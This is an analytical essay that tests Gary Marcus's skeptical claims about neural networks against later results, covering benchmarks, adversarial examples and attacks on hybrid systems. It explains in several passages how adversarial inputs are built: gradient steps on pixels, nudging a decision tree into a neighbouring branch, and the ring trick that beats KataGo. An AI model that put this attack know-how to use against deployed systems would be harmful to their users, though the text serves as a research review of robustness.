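The last row exaggerates the progress for the same reason that Alexander's retest did. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a conventional network had misclassified, so similar networks were bound to do badly on it. The ObjectNet pictures weren't chosen that way, and on them the conventional classifier scored 44 points lower than on ImageNet, while CLIP scored four points lower.

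Also in 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed volunteers and networks the same distorted pictures, for example with noise added or the colors changed. The best networks, again mostly those with the most training data, did better than the volunteers on most of the tests. But the volunteers saw each picture only briefly, and the networks still tended to make mistakes on different pictures than people did.

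These results would have surprised anyone who expected classifiers to stay bad at unfamiliar views. They don't contradict Marcus's theory of the training space, under which networks do well where they have plenty of data. A collection of 400 million pictures probably includes many more vehicles on their sides than one of a million. But if the theory fits both the earlier failures and the improvement, its supporters need to specify which pictures a network trained on much of the web will still misclassify. They can't do that with the loose version Marcus has used since 2018.

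### Games, distractors and rules

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Marcus described a 2017 experiment in which Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious altered the game slightly. A successor to DeepMind's Atari program failed when they changed the paddle's height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such programs had never learned what a paddle or a wall was.

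Programs of the same kind still fail this way. In 2025 Quentin Delfosse, Jannis Blüml and colleagues made simpler versions of Atari games and tested programs that had learned the originals by trial and error. The programs did much worse on the easier versions, whereas people do not. This result strongly supports the skeptics, though it concerns only networks trained on a single game.

Jia and Liang's distractor sentences are harder to follow up. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists irrelevant information as a cause of errors in language models. It also cites studies in which models that had to combine two facts from different documents did worse when distractors were added. Those studies used other tasks, so they don't show whether a current model would lose half its accuracy on Jia and Liang's passages, as the sixteen models of 2017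 did.

The outcome is clearer for Lake and Baroni's experiments on recombining familiar parts. In 2017 they trained networks to turn short commands into actions. A network that had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and the single word "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". In 2023 they reported that a standard type of network could solve this kind of problem if trained differently, on thousands of small made-up languages in turn, each with new word meanings to work out from a few examples. It then got nearly all the combinations right, and on a similar task with invented words it did about as well as people. It still failed on commands that called for longer sequences of actions than it had practiced.

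The 2023 network recombined words without built-in symbols or variables, which is evidence against the view that a system needs them to do so. Marcus's 2001 forecast was about simple recurrent networks with ordinary training, so the new result doesn't test it. A skeptic could also say that the training brought "jump twice" inside the training space by giving the network thousands of puzzles of the same form. That would fit the network's failure on longer commands, which the training had not covered.

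The networks that Marcus studied still fail to extend the identity rule, because a connection whose input is always zero learns nothing. Fixing this would require changing the network, its inputs or its training. In 2018 Marcus pointed to newer evidence from Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind, who tried to teach a standard network the counting game Fizz-Buzz, in which players replace multiples of three with "fizz" and multiples of five with "buzz". They concluded that the network had not captured the general rules.

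Multiplying long numbers is a fairer test of the 1998 forecast than copying odd numbers, because a modern language model's training text is full of odd numbers but can't include every product. Song and colleagues report that language models working without a calculator quickly get worse as the numbers grow. One study they cite found that models did better on the first digit of a product than on the last. For anyone who knows the rule, the last digit is much easier. For example, 3,847 × 5,923 ends in 1 because 7 × 3 is 21. The first digit depends on the size of the whole product, which one can estimate without following the rule exactly. This pattern is what one would expect from Marcus's account, though a model with a calculator can avoid the problem entirely.

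### Chollet's puzzles

The best public record of how fast models master unfamiliar rules comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests created by François Chollet, whom Marcus had quoted in 2018 on diminishing returns. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help much. In the third, the test-taker must explore small games without instructions.

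The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 solved 65.7% of the puzzles in the benchmark's first version at $0.51 each. The smaller GPT-5 Mini solved 54.3% of them but only 4.4% of the puzzles in the second version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that a newer Google model scored 98% on the first version at almost the same price as GPT-5.

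Every model's score then fell to almost zero on the third version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all of the new games. A preview of the same Gemini model scored 0.37%.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (revised in April) | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
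| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two scores are from the same day, and the gap between them started an argument. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each screen, passes the model's moves to the game and can control how much of the earlier play the model still sees. The ARC Prize Foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons with other models because that score came from its standard harness, which is the same for every company (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). The second harness manages the model's memory of the game with features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web responded with an article headlined *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

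Which score matters depends on the forecast. Anyone who predicted that no company would soon build a system that could learn these games was wrong. The lower score is the right test of a forecast about what the network can do without specially designed help, and even that score is more than a hundred times the best from six months earlier.

The series partly supports both sides. A model that had nearly mastered one kind of unfamiliar puzzle failed almost completely at the next, as the skeptics would expect, but the failure lasted only months. The three versions also differ in more than their rules. Exploring a game takes many steps and a good memory of what has already happened, so the drop from 98% to 0.37% doesn't measure brittleness alone.

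### More discs on the same tower

Apple's 2025 study of the Tower of Hanoi seems to avoid that difficulty, because adding a disc makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules. Marcus had emphasized the finding that Claude often solved the puzzle with seven discs but almost never with eight. In the best-known reply, a short paper called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen objected that the solutions for the largest towers were too long for the models to write out, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Song and colleagues mention the study and add that its design may have lowered the scores unfairly.

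In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's paper as an error-ridden joke generated by AI. Lawsen did write it as a joke, with Claude's help, and it did contain mistakes. But its objection still holds, because a puzzle without a solution is a bad test of reasoning.

The objection about length holds for tall towers but not for eight discs, the case Marcus cared about, so the collapse there needs another explanation. If each move takes about ten word fragments to write down, the 32,767 moves for fifteen discs need more than 300,000 fragments, which was too long an answer for any of the models tested. The 255 moves for eight discs need about 2,550, roughly the length of a magazine article.

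Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for fifteen discs. The models evidently had the rule in some form but could not carry it out step by step for long. An optimist would call this a minor problem, since a computer can run the program, but Marcus sees it as an example of his old complaint that networks can't apply a rule reliably to every number.

Marcus saw further confirmation in a 2026 study from Tufts University by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, who tested robots controlled by networks that combine vision and language. He wrote that these worked fine on small versions of the Tower of Hanoi and broke down on larger ones. But in the figures he quotes, the better of the two networks succeeded only 34% of the time with three blocks, and neither succeeded with four. The better network hadn't mastered the easy version, so its failure on the harder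 one is weak evidence about whether it can extend a rule.

### The same mistakes in new forms

The survey by Song and colleagues provides the broadest evidence that failures return after researchers fix particular examples. They separate outright failures from what they call robustness issues, where a model gives a good answer and then a bad one after a change that shouldn't matter. For example, testers have reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, renamed the variables in a piece of code, or changed the characters' names in a word problem.

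The skeptics' clearest case is reasoning about other people's beliefs. Psychologists test this in children by asking, for instance, what someone will expect to find in a box whose label is wrong. GPT-3 mostly failed such tests. Newer models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, pass many of the standard ones but still lack a stable grasp of the problem, since small changes to the story cause errors.

Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. This recalls the oldest argument in the debate, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 claim that a network might learn one thought without its close relative. The match is loose, because they were writing about the ability to think a thought at all, and a language model can produce both sentences. The curse doesn't affect BERT, a neural network that learns from the words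 on both sides of a gap instead of always predicting the next one. That suggests the problem comes from training in one direction rather than from neural networks as such.

In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus presented a survey by Song and colleagues as proof that even the latest systems have major problems with reasoning, "everywhere they looked". But Song and colleagues were looking for failures, and they don't estimate how often models fail overall. They say that the literature may over-represent some kinds of failure. Many of the studies they cite tested models from 2023 and 2024. The most advanced models they name as having trouble with physics are o1 and o3-mini, which were well behind the best by the time the survey appeared in February 2026. They decline to say whether language models reason as people do.

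There are also examples of failures in newer models. Marcus granted that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" but reported that it did no better than its predecessors at labeling the parts of things in pictures, although GPT-5 may have been using an older program to draw the pictures. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, describes an informal 2026 test that asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The right answer is to drive, since the car needs to be there. The models failed in 21 of 51 runs. With extended reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in exactly the same words.

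The car-wash question is the kind Davis and Marcus could have written in 2020. It shows that mistakes like those they described still occur but, like any list of failures, it doesn't show how common they are. Because the wording is identical, the four GPT models' failures also count as closer to one failure than four.

### When the skeptics' reply can be tested

Marcus made the standard reply in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), arguing that newer models had fixed some of the examples he and Davis had published, but not the general problems behind them. He named six of these problems, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects and people.

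A claim about a class of failures is reasonable if someone can write new questions of that class without knowing how the model will do on them. Davis and Marcus's own retest allows a rough check. GPT-3 correctly answered five of seven consecutive questions about keeping track of people and things, including who was left at a party and what was left on a desk, but it got all four questions about eclipses seen from the Moon wrong. These samples are too small to prove much, but testing every new model on a few hundred new questions of each type would show which problems were general and which had gone away.

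Marcus instead proposed a bet that, if OpenAI gave him and Davis free access to GPT-4, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. The bet had a deadline and a named system, but no minimum number of failures. Alexander could have expected the same result, since he had predicted only that new models would fix old mistakes, not that they would make none. Marcus also allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs instead of one, so he could win even if the model had improved a great deal.

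He also wrote that he could retire if language models without symbolic help ever stopped being "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world". That claim can't be scored as right or wrong, because he can say the weakness remains as long as any failure turns up.

The LessWrong post asked him for a stricter test, a set of questions that make GPT-4 look foolish and mostly still work on GPT-5. One commenter argued that if some kinds of problem are hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a test that stays hard for them. Song and colleagues recommend building such a test by keeping the old hard cases, adding new ones and rerunning both on every major model.

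Another commenter defended changing the examples from one model to the next, arguing that any important thing a model can't do is a fair reply to the claim that it is as flexible as a person. This argument works against claims about AGI, because a single serious gap is enough to refute them, but it doesn't support a forecast that the gaps share one cause or that more training will never close them.

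A prediction about a whole class of failures can be precise. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that because language models learn by predicting the next word, they should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same.

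Anyone can test that idea by writing new questions and predicting which ones a model will get wrong more often. If the model did equally well on the questions predicted to be harder and easier, that would be evidence against the idea. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests when OpenAI released o1. It was much better overall than earlier models, but it still did better when the correct answer was a likely one.

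## Whether the skeptics' explanation fits adversarial examples

Networks could stay easy to fool for decades even if Marcus is wrong about the cause. Researchers have offered at least half a dozen other explanations of adversarial examples, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the field has not agreed on any of them.

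### What Marcus's explanation implies

In his 2018 critique, Marcus wrote that networks' vulnerability to being fooled could be seen as an extension of their failure to generalize outside the training space, but he gave no mechanism. Taken at face value, the claim implies that adversarial images lie farther from the training examples than the images a network gets right, and that training on enough adversarial images would enable a network to handle them.

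The implication about distance looks false. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 brightness values, and the standard attack changes each by at most 8 out of 255. A common way to measure the distance between two pictures is to put the values on a scale from 0 to 1, square the difference in each value, and add up the results. The attack moves a picture by at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, while two pictures of random static are about 512 apart. A new photograph of a horse normally differs from every training photograph by far more than 3, and the network still labels it correctly. The attacker can even start from a training photograph, which leaves the altered picture closer to the training set than almost any new photograph.

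The implication about training fits the evidence better, since adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kinds of change it was trained on. Marcus noted that altered copies of training examples can broaden the training space, at least in vision. But almost any theory would predict that such training helps, so this is weak evidence for his theory.

### Small changes that add up

*Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020), which discusses Marcus's critique, attributes failures under tiny pixel changes to overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training examples instead of general patterns. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had already given a good reason to doubt this. Networks that had each memorized different accidents should make different mistakes, but an image made to fool one network often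 fools others, even those trained on different examples. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues started their own explanation with the linear classifier, whose score is the sum of the pixel values xᵢ, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. If an attacker adds a small change ηᵢ to each pixel, the new score is

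Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + ηᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢηᵢ

The old score is Σ wᵢxᵢ, so the attack has shifted it by Σ wᵢηᵢ. The attacker may choose any ηᵢ between −ε and ε. Each product wᵢηᵢ is largest when the change has its full size and the same sign as the weight, which makes the product ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

ε × Σ|wᵢ| = ε × n × m

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. With more pixels the shift grows, although no single pixel changes any more than before.

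Suppose a logistic classifier tells handwritten 3s from 7s in pictures of 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. A score of 4.6 means that it assigns a 99% probability to a 3. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.25 in the most harmful direction lowers the score by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05, or 9.8. The score falls to −5.2, which means a probability of more than 99% for a 7. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by only 0.25 × √784 × 0.05, or 0.35. The probability of a 3 stays at about 99%.

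Both altered pictures are the same distance from the original, so the direction of the change must explain why only one of them fools the classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real linear classifier in this way, its error rate on 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

Designers build deep networks largely from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. To test whether they are linear enough to explain adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the gradient once, at the original picture, and took a single full-sized step. This is the best possible attack only if the network is linear. The attack fooled a deep network on 89.4% of digits. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks made of many small steps work even better, which suggests that a network's nonlinearity matters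 too.

### Patterns that are real but fragile

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that attackers exploit patterns that networks have learned correctly. Andrew Ilyas explained to *Communications of the ACM* that a dog's floppy ear is a robust feature because it still indicates a dog after small changes to the pixels. A very faint pattern may also indicate the right class, but an attacker can easily hide it or make it resemble a pattern from another class.

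To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary CIFAR-10 training pictures and chose a new label for each at random. If a picture of a dog drew the label "cat", they altered it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". A person would still have seen a dog, with the wrong label. They trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, while guessing would have scored 10%.

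The network could not have learned this from the visible animals, since they had nothing to do with the labels. It must have learned from the faint patterns the attack had added, which must also occur in real photographs of cats. In a stricter version of the experiment, all pictures of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animals would have misclassified every test picture. Accuracy was still about 44%. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, concluded that such features are more than accidents of one training set.

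This result counts against Marcus's explanation, because the network goes wrong by relying on patterns that it has successfully generalized to new photographs. The result fits much better with another sentence in his 2018 paper, about reading programs and distractor sentences, which says that the patterns deep learning extracts are "more superficial than they initially appear". But relying on a superficial pattern is a different fault from failing to generalize, because such a pattern can be perfectly reliable until someone tampers with it.

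The experiment also helps explain why robust classifiers are less accurate on normal pictures. As Ilyas told Communications of the ACM, adversarial training forces a network to ignore useful information.

### Errors that are never far away

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial problem without images, in which a classifier had to decide which of two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, a point came from. They proved that if a classifier gets even a small part of one sphere wrong, the average point on that sphere is close to an error, and that this distance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

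Suppose a classifier labels points on an ordinary globe, and its errors fill a cap around the north pole covering 1% of the surface. The nearest error to a point on the equator is about 1.3 times the globe's radius away in a straight line. On a sphere with 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies near the equator, and a cap covering 1% of it begins only about a tenth of a radius from the equator. Shrinking the cap to a millionth of the surface only doubles that distance. No other arrangement of the errors would put them farther away on average, so a classifier can be almost perfect on random tests and still have an error close to nearly every point.

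These errors lie on the sphere and were as likely as any other points to appear in training, so they aren't outside the training space in any ordinary sense. It is unclear how far this argument applies to photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data are spread widely enough. It also cites a proof that they are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region, as photographs of horses may well do.

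Other theorists have proved, in a series of papers that includes *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), that small adversarial changes exist even in untrained networks with random weights. For some of these networks, the size of the change relative to the input is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that would be about 2%, ignoring constants. Marcus's explanation cannot apply to an untrained network, because it has no training space for an input to fall outside, although training could add further causes.

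### Too few examples or too few weights

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust accuracy can require far more data than ordinary accuracy. In the simple model they analyzed, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robustness in that model grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. An ImageNet picture, as networks usually receive it, has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the minimum number of examples would be seven times as high by that rule.

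This result supports Marcus, who listed deep learning's need for large amounts of data among the problems that stem from the training space. The record CIFAR-10 classifier's use of 300 million artificial pictures is also consistent with his claim. But the minimum holds for any method that learns from the same examples, so it is no reason to blame neural networks in particular.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke looked for the shortage in the network instead. In 2021 they proved, under fairly general conditions, that a model with p adjustable weights that closely fits n noisy examples of d values each must have a steepness of at least roughly

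√(nd / p)

Steepness here means how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. To fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures smoothly, a network would need about 50,000 × 3,072 weights, or 154 million. With a hundredth as many, it would have to be about ten times as steep. If having too few weights is the main cause of adversarial examples, the remedy is a larger network, which is what optimists about scaling recommend. But the proof shows only that small networks can't be smooth, not that training will make large ones smooth. Large networks trained without a defense are still easy to fool.

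### Many features in few units

Two recent papers trace the weakness to the way networks store what they have learned. A layer of a network often has to represent more features than it has units. It can do this if each feature has its own direction, meaning a pattern of activity across the units, and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Its cost is interference, because activating one feature also activates others a little. If aⱼ is the strength of feature j and vⱼ its direction, the network's reading of that feature is

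aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. A normal picture might activate two of them at full strength, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1, as much as a real cat would. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels.

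Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. In general, the more features a network represented, the easier it was to fool, and adversarial training reduced the number of features represented. They could not control this number in a real image classifier, but they found that attacked images activated about 2.8 times as many features as normal ones in the last group of layers.

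Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated which input changes should best fool their toy networks, and a computer search found nearly the same attacks. When they gave a network as many units as classes, so that no features had to overlap, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Their account also helps explain why the same attack can work on more than one network. When strong correlations in the data forced networks to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks on one network also fooled another, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement to chance.

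The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. When ten classes had to pass through two units, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16. Heavy weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, raised it again even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it causes the vulnerability in every case.

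Marcus could welcome this account, because the attack activates a combination of features that natural pictures never activate. But under his 1998 definition, a new combination of familiar feature values lies inside the training space, and only the looser 2018 version would put it outside.

### Close in pixels, unlike any photograph

The skeptics' best reply is that an image can be close to a photograph in its pixel values and still be unlike anything in nature. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pictures, which researchers call the data manifold. A slightly altered photograph can fall just outside it, where a network trained only on natural photographs may do anything. Goodfellow and colleagues, while defending their own explanation, similarly concluded that models built from linear parts "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data".

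This reply may be linked to Marcus's number-copying networks, whose weights for the last digit kept their random starting values because that digit never varied in training. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, out of a possible 3,072. The training pictures hardly vary in most other directions, so training may leave the network's response to changes in those directions close to its random starting point, which an attacker can exploit. Marcus did not spell this out, but it would supply the mechanism his claim lacks.

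Salvatore and colleagues found evidence that networks do behave strangely on images unlike photographs. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, and to people they still looked like static. A set of "cats" that large comes close to every possible picture, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

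Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had narrower sets, though even the best network's set still varied in about 250 ways. A few samples from the narrowest sets looked like real horses and dogs. The link between robustness and narrower sets is a correlation, however, and adversarial training might produce each separately.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) more directly tested the reply that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They found that ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold. But when they confined the attacker to an approximation of the manifold, they still found adversarial examples. Resisting those was essentially the same as being accurate on new pictures, which suggests that they are ordinary errors. The reply therefore accounts for the usual attacks, but not for all attacks.

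Leaving the manifold can't be the whole cause, because random noise also takes a picture off it, usually without changing the label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy copies of the examples, which should have taught them something about the space around the original pictures. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits. Training on attacked pictures instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

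Another problem with the proposed link to the number-copying networks is that attacks made for one network often work on another. If attackers were exploiting leftover traces of the random starting values, each network would have its own weak directions, and attacks would rarely transfer. Those traces also could not have taught the second network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment to recognize real cats.

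Some engineers have built defenses on the idea behind the reply. Communications of the ACM describes Defense-GAN, from the University of Maryland, which used an image-generating network to rebuild each image without the fine noise typical of attacks. It was hard to fool until another team beat it with larger-scale distortions. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel compared an image with the training examples at every layer of a network and found that attacked images tended to resemble several classes at once. That fits the reply, but researchers later found attacks that worked against this method too. Both defenses may have failed only because it is hard to measure how natural an image is.

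CLIP's results are a reason to treat adversarial examples separately from unfamiliar views. The model handled household objects at odd angles almost as well as ordinary photographs, but training on 400 million captioned pictures had not made it hard to fool. Salvatore and colleagues found that the pictures it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like static and varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions. The pictures it matched to a string of gibberish looked and varied much the same way.

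### How the accounts bear on Marcus's explanation

| Proposed cause | Bearing on Marcus's explanation |
|---|---|
| Small changes add up across many pixels | Against: direction matters more than distance |
| Networks use real but fragile patterns | Against: the patterns hold for new photographs |
| Errors are never far away in many dimensions | Against on spheres, uncertain for photographs |
| Networks are vulnerable even with random weights | Against, though training may add other causes |
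| Robustness takes more examples | For, but it applies to every method of learning |
| Small networks cannot be smooth | Neutral: the shortage is in the network, not the data |
| Features overlap in too few units | Neutral: it depends on which definition of the training space one uses |
| Networks accept far too many pictures as members of a class | For, in the looser version of 2018 |

Stevinson and colleagues think it likely that several of these causes operate together, in which case Marcus's explanation could be right about part of the weakness. But his explanation is much less useful for predicting attacks than for predicting which numbers a network will fail to copy. Nobody could use the training space to predict which of two equally small changes to a picture will fool a classifier. We can predict this for a linear model with Goodfellow's sum, and almost as well for toy networks with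 the overlaps between features.

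## Whether hybrid systems, other learners and people are less easily fooled

Marcus forecasts that systems combining neural networks with symbolic methods will be more reliable than neural networks alone, which could be true even if he is wrong about what causes adversarial examples. Researchers have rarely tested this forecast by attacking both kinds of system. When they have, the hybrid's explicit rules prevented errors that violated them, but attackers could often find other errors that the rules allowed.

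### Decision trees and hand-written rules

Attackers can also fool learning systems that contain no neural network. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which were then among neural networks' main rivals. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. One of the systems they attacked screened PDF files for malicious code. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow fooled several more kinds of learner, including decision trees.

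A decision tree labels a picture using a series of questions, such as whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, and each answer determines the next question. The gradient is useless to an attacker because most tiny changes to the picture leave every answer the same. But an attacker who knows the tree can look for a nearby branch that ends in a different label and change only the pixels needed to reach it. If the two labels are one question apart and that pixel's brightness is 0.52, lowering it to 0.49 changes the label.

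This is awkward for the skeptics, because a trained tree is a list of explicit, readable rules, much like an expert system's. Marcus could reply that the problem is learning from examples, which trees and neural networks both do. He may be right, but hybrids would then have the same problem, because their neural parts also learn from examples.

Hand-written rules avoid some of this. An attacker can't nudge a program that adds two typed numbers into an error, because a typed 3 has no faint patterns to exploit. But hand-written rules fail on cases their programmers did not foresee, as MYCIN's did with cholera. Marcus himself wrote in 2018 that symbolic systems "have often proven to be brittle". Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, also say that such systems need a predetermined set of facts and struggle with novelty. Scheutz's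 laboratory at Tufts University builds hybrids. Hand-written rules never came close to neural networks at recognizing photographs, so there is hardly anything to compare on that task.

### A Go program that looks ahead

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers attacked it, combines a neural network with an explicit search. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. For a given position, KataGo's network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search then tries out sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spends more time on the sequences that look best. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

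In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network as often as they liked but could not see its weights. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same attacker.

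They trained another attacker against the version with the rule, and it learned a different trick. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

This attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of only 50 games. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games, probably because the search relies on the network's evaluations. If the network evaluates a doomed ring as safe, the search won't reveal the mistake until it reaches the capture.

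The attacker was otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games listed in *Human games*, a page of game records from the project. His colleague Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the ring trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defenses. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. For the third, they built a Go program around a different type of network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

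| Defense | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, first attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, second attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, and programs trained against a particular attacker usually beat it afterwards. But apart from the attacker in the first row, which got KataGo to give away stones for nothing, all the attackers in the table used some version of the ring. People find these versions much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The programs that had trained against rings still lost to slightly different ones. In 1998, Marcus described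 a similar failure to extend a rule.

Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* had drawn a similar lesson from Pelrine's victories before the follow-up study. Marcus wrote that nobody can be sure "deep-learning-driven AI" will extend what it has learned to new circumstances, however good it looks. He recalled wondering how well AlphaGo would handle weird styles of play outside its training set.

Marcus's post doesn't mention the search or say whether he considers KataGo a hybrid. But he has counted AlphaGo as one, and KataGo has the same basic design, so its defeats should count against hybrids if AlphaGo's victories count for them. A list of hybrids he gave in 2026 includes the protein program AlphaFold and the geometry program AlphaGeometry but no program that plays Go.

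Marcus could fairly blame KataGo's losses on its network, since the network misjudged the rings and the search made KataGo harder to beat. But a hybrid still makes its network's mistakes unless its symbolic part corrects them, and KataGo's search mostly failed to correct them. In a conference talk on the first study, Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues (2023) concluded that superhuman performance and planning are not enough for robustness.

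### Attacking hybrids and networks side by side

KataGo shows that a hybrid can be easy to fool, but not whether a network without any symbolic part would be even easier to fool. To find out, researchers have to attack two systems that differ only in whether they have a symbolic part. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* raised this question in 2019. But Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, still describe resistance to attack as comparatively underexplored in hybrids, which researchers often assume to be robust by design.

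*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrids with ordinary networks on images and speech. In one task, a system was given images of up to five handwritten digits and had to output their sum. Both versions processed the images with the same kind of network. The ordinary version passed that network's output to further layers, which had to learn addition from examples. In the hybrid, the network estimated which digit each image showed, and a short program added the digits. The attacker knew both the network's weights and the program, and could change each pixel's brightness by up to 3% of the full range.

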